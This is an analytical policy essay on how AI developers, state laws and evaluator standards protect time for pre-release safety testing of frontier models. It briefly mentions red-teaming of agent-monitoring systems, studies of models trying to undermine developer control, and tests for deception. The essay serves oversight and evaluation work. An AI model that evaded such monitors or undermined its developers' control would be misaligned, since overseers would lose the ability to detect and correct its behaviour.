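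Testers have written their own standard, AEF-1. Its founding backers include METR, RAND and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Under the standard, testers should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The provision doesn't specify a number of days. The standard is voluntary, so a developer that offers too little access risks only criticism.

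AEF-1 has drawn more criticism over independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that evaluators filling in the AEF-1 checklist state whether they "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic before Anthropic's stock market listing was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist did not catch this, but METR disclosed it.

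Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. This is the more serious problem for testing time, and Lawrence Chan described the same pressure to Axios.

### Release gates and their exits

Most release gates in AI safety frameworks block a launch only when a test finds something dangerous, so a rushed test that misses the danger can let the launch go ahead. A gate may therefore protect testing time less well than a required minimum number of days, even though it can block a launch altogether.

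The clearest condition on release is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which models with "High" capability are held back until the risks "are sufficiently minimized", in the wording METR quotes. For "Critical" capability, safeguards must be in place even during development. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group. The commitment to outside testing is much weaker, because OpenAI will work with third parties only "when available and feasible", and a tight schedule could easily rule that out.

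The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would make it embarrassing to use the clause casually. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its safeguards could be stronger than the rival's and still be weak if the rival has almost none.

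The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case before the external launch of any model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. For large-scale internal use, this version extended the requirement only to models that are very good at AI research. Its promise on outside tests is again to use them "as appropriate".

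In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the firmest promise of the three. Since 2023, its policy had required it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises an unconditional pause. Anthropic still said it would delay in some circumstances, chiefly if it believed it was well ahead of its rivals. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

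Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was competition. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to study the most advanced models. It also doubted that a single company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. Dropping a promise that a company no longer expects to keep has some merit, since outsiders might otherwise rely on it.

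But the old promise was valuable because it would have applied even when stopping would have hurt the company. Anthropic dropped it as its models were approaching the levels at which it might have mattered. The decision about whether to stop used to follow from a rule. It now depends on what executives think at the time, including about rivals, and executives under pressure tend to find reasons to continue. Staff at other companies also lost an example they could have pointed to.

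The new reports let outsiders disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, so it could improve the next decision but was too late to delay the one it examined.

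Looser wording is normal across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

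The scores cover what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over two poor test results that its framework did not obviously require it to act on. A company could also ignore an excellent framework, which by itself can at most make that easier to notice.

### What three American states require

State laws have started to turn these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

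| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same, after amendments | Publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Before a launch | Publish a report on the model, including how far outside evaluators were involved | A similar report | The framework must cover the use of third parties |
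| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not compared here |
| In force | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Not compared here |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. METR quotes the law as requiring these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

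The California law requires a company to keep its own promises but lets the company choose them. A developer that promises 20 days of outside testing and allows three could face a fine, while one that promises testing "as appropriate" probably could not. This perversely gives lawyers a reason to remove firm numbers from frameworks. But a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so a quiet change shortly before a launch would not stay secret for long. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

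The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The remaining differences include New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its new state office to oversee developers.

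Illinois adds a requirement that large developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", according to the text that Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An auditor could compare the tests a framework required with the tests the company ran. But a yearly audit would usually come after the launch, and at the current pace a developer might release half a dozen models between audits. None of the three laws seems to set a minimum number of days for testing.

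A million-dollar fine is also very small compared with the cost of delay. A developer that rents a data centre for $1.2 billion a year pays $1 million in rent about every seven hours. The fines will matter mainly because of the publicity and lawsuits that follow them.

### People who can stop a launch

Rules still need to be applied by someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. NASA's inquiry into the Columbia accident proposed such an authority for the shuttle. At AI companies, the nearest equivalents are boards and their committees. Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, has been able to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, can elect directors.

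Both bodies are outside the daily management of a release, which is an advantage but also makes them depend on managers for information. TSB's directors could have stopped the bank's migration, but the memo they received on load tests did not mention the untested data centre. A safety committee needs to hear directly from testers, including about what they did not have time to do. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI's committee blocking a launch that managers wanted.

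Outsiders working inside the company could supply that information. In an embedded assessment, as this is called, evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days inside OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

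In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to go much further. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI.

| Company | Outside group | What they have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access, from October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site |
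| OpenAI | METR and Goodfire | Part of the same first phase |

Four months is much better than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to study models during training, testing and internal use, looking for attempts to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower pilot on how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. In both pilots, evaluators can start before OpenAI sets a launch date for the next model, so they lose less testing time if the model is late.

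These arrangements are still voluntary, though, and OpenAI's looks smaller than its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had picked credible partners and deserved credit for acting without being forced to, but that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

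Evaluators' independence is also a problem. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, but Accenture also has a large partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Either tie would make a favourable or damning report harder to trust, though it doesn't mean the assessment will be wrong.

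Embedded evaluators can find a problem and still have no power over the launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's trust, and eventually to a government agency if that fails. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months, from which the company could remove only sensitive information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is normal practice for security flaws, but without a firm time limit, a model could launch before customers learn what the assessors found.

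The last resort is for an employee to speak up. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The people who described GPT-4o's tests to the Washington Post feared retaliation, but this protection might not have covered them. Knowing that the tests had been rushed did not mean they knew the model was dangerous, and a short test breaks the law only if the company had promised a longer one.

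### Making a delay cheaper

The measures described so far are meant to protect testing from pressure to meet a launch date. Companies can also plan ahead to make delays less damaging, so that managers are more likely to accept them.

Developers can protect testing time by releasing a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of companies and organisations that maintain important software. They could repair flaws before models with similar skills became widely available, and Anthropic could announce the model and earn some money from it without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required this restriction, so the decision shows good judgement more than an effective rule for blocking unsafe releases.

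Two months later the US government asked OpenAI to do something similar with GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request gave OpenAI an outside reason for the delay, which may have made it easier to explain to customers. It also let officials decide which businesses got the model first, with no published standard for choosing them.

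A preview is likely to reveal a rare fault only if enough people use it. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000. A preview with 5,000 users has a 39% chance of producing at least one case, while one with 50,000 users has a chance of over 99%. The smaller preview would still harm far fewer people than a launch to 100 million, which would harm about 10,000. Staged release is therefore better at limiting the harm from faults than at finding rare ones. It does not address harm that a model causes inside the company before any customer has access.

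A developer can more simply keep the launch date private until the final decision, so that it has no public promise to break. The White House's public promise of an October launch discouraged HealthCare.gov's main contractor from asking for more time. Customers dislike surprises, but software companies can give them a few weeks' notice once the tests are complete. Secrecy removes only some of the pressure, because staff will still know the internal date, and drug reviewers seem to hurry before Christmas without any announcement.

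Better estimates reduce the need to delay. Some good evidence supports reference class forecasting, which bases an estimate on how similar projects turned out. In 2016, Batselier and Vanhoucke compared it with standard forecasting methods using data from real projects, and it performed best for both time and cost. That fits what Buehler and colleagues found with their students.

An AI developer could use its past overruns to set a launch date. Suppose that on eight of its last ten models, building ran over by 30% or less. For a model with 12 weeks of planned building and 4 of testing, the developer would allow 15.6 weeks for building and set the launch 19.6 weeks after the start instead of 16. It would also reserve the 4 weeks for testing, so that nobody could use them to finish the model. If building ran 40% over and took 16.8 weeks, the launch would move back by 1.2 weeks. Without the reservation,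 the launch date could stay fixed and testing would shrink to 2.8 weeks.

Reserving time for testing matters as much as forecasting how much will be needed. The HealthCare.gov project began with six months in reserve and used nearly all of it before testing started. If a new model has abilities that need new kinds of tests, a forecast based on records from earlier models will be too low, though probably still better than one made without them.

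### Publishing what testers left undone

A developer could immediately, and with little effort, start publishing the testing window for every release. For each tester, the developer would list the dates of access, the version tested, the tests planned but not finished, and any changes made to the model afterwards. Readers could then see whether a clean result came after four weeks of testing or three days.

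Some laws and agreements already provide for disclosure about outside testing. SB 53 requires a summary of how much outside evaluators were involved, but not how long they had. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work inside the company, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Anthropic could redact confidential information from METR's review, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether the redacted material mattered to its conclusions. These rights place very little burden on the developer, and they make it harder to present a short test as a full one.

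Publishing how long testing lasted does more to protect testing time for the next release than for the current one, because a system card usually appears on launch day. Congress, by contrast, graded federal agencies on their preparations for the year 2000 while they still had time to improve. If companies published the planned testing window beforehand, outsiders could notice when it shrank. A company that didn't want to reveal its launch plans to rivals could give the plan to an auditor in advance and publish a comparison of planned and actual testing time later. Some companies would pad their plans or count days when testers had no working access, so the evaluators, not the developer, should confirm the figures.

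### Safety deadlines slip too

Safety work has deadlines too, and companies have faced few consequences for missing them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies of the twenty that had published frameworks. xAI released a draft during the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. It published that version in August, about three months late, and kept releasing models in the meantime.

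Governments also miss or postpone their deadlines. The AI Act required the EU's code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules it was meant to explain took effect. The act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

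The EU had a reasonable argument for the second delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and companies wouldn't have known how to follow the rules without them. Engineers make the same argument for postponing a launch when the tests aren't ready. But while NASA's InSight spacecraft stayed on the ground during its postponement, companies could keep selling the systems that the EU's delayed rules were supposed to cover.

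This could happen to newer commitments as well. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that the EU's AI Office is still collecting expert advice on embedded evaluations. A simple remedy would be to make a company's next model launch conditional on publishing its framework and its last promised risk report. Managers would then have a reason to staff the safety paperwork, because finishing it late would delay the launch.

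### Who pays for waiting

While extra testing delays a release, the developer keeps paying for its data centres, and patients, businesses and the people who defend computer networks wait longer for a model that could help them. Charnock and colleagues accept that hosting evaluators takes staff time and may slow other work.

Competition is the harder objection, and it was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause. If a careful company waits, some of its customers may move to a rival whose model is more dangerous, and the world could end up worse off. Whether it does depends on how many people move. Suppose a model would harm u users in every million if it launched now and w after more testing, while the rival's model harms r. Waiting reduces the total harm as long as

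share of users who switch < (u − w) ÷ (r − w)

Suppose a model would harm 10 users in a million if released now and 6 if released after a delay, while a rival's model harms 14. Waiting is then better unless more than half the users leave for the rival, which seems unlikely during a two-week delay. If the rival's model harms 46 in a million, the limit falls to 10%. The objection that a delay sends users to a more harmful model is therefore strong when rivals are reckless and customers switch easily, but weak when rivals are about as careful as the company that waits. The formula covers only harm to users. It leaves out the argument that a company that falls behind loses influence over how others behave, which is hard to test and can be used to excuse almost any shortcut.

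A shared rule would remove much of the problem, because no company gains by ignoring a wait that applies to everyone. The EU's code and the state laws move toward such a rule, but they largely let companies decide how long to wait. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slowing frontier development together, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Starting with evaluators makes sense because a company would have much less to fear from another two weeks of tests if it could trust an outsider's report that its rivals were also waiting.
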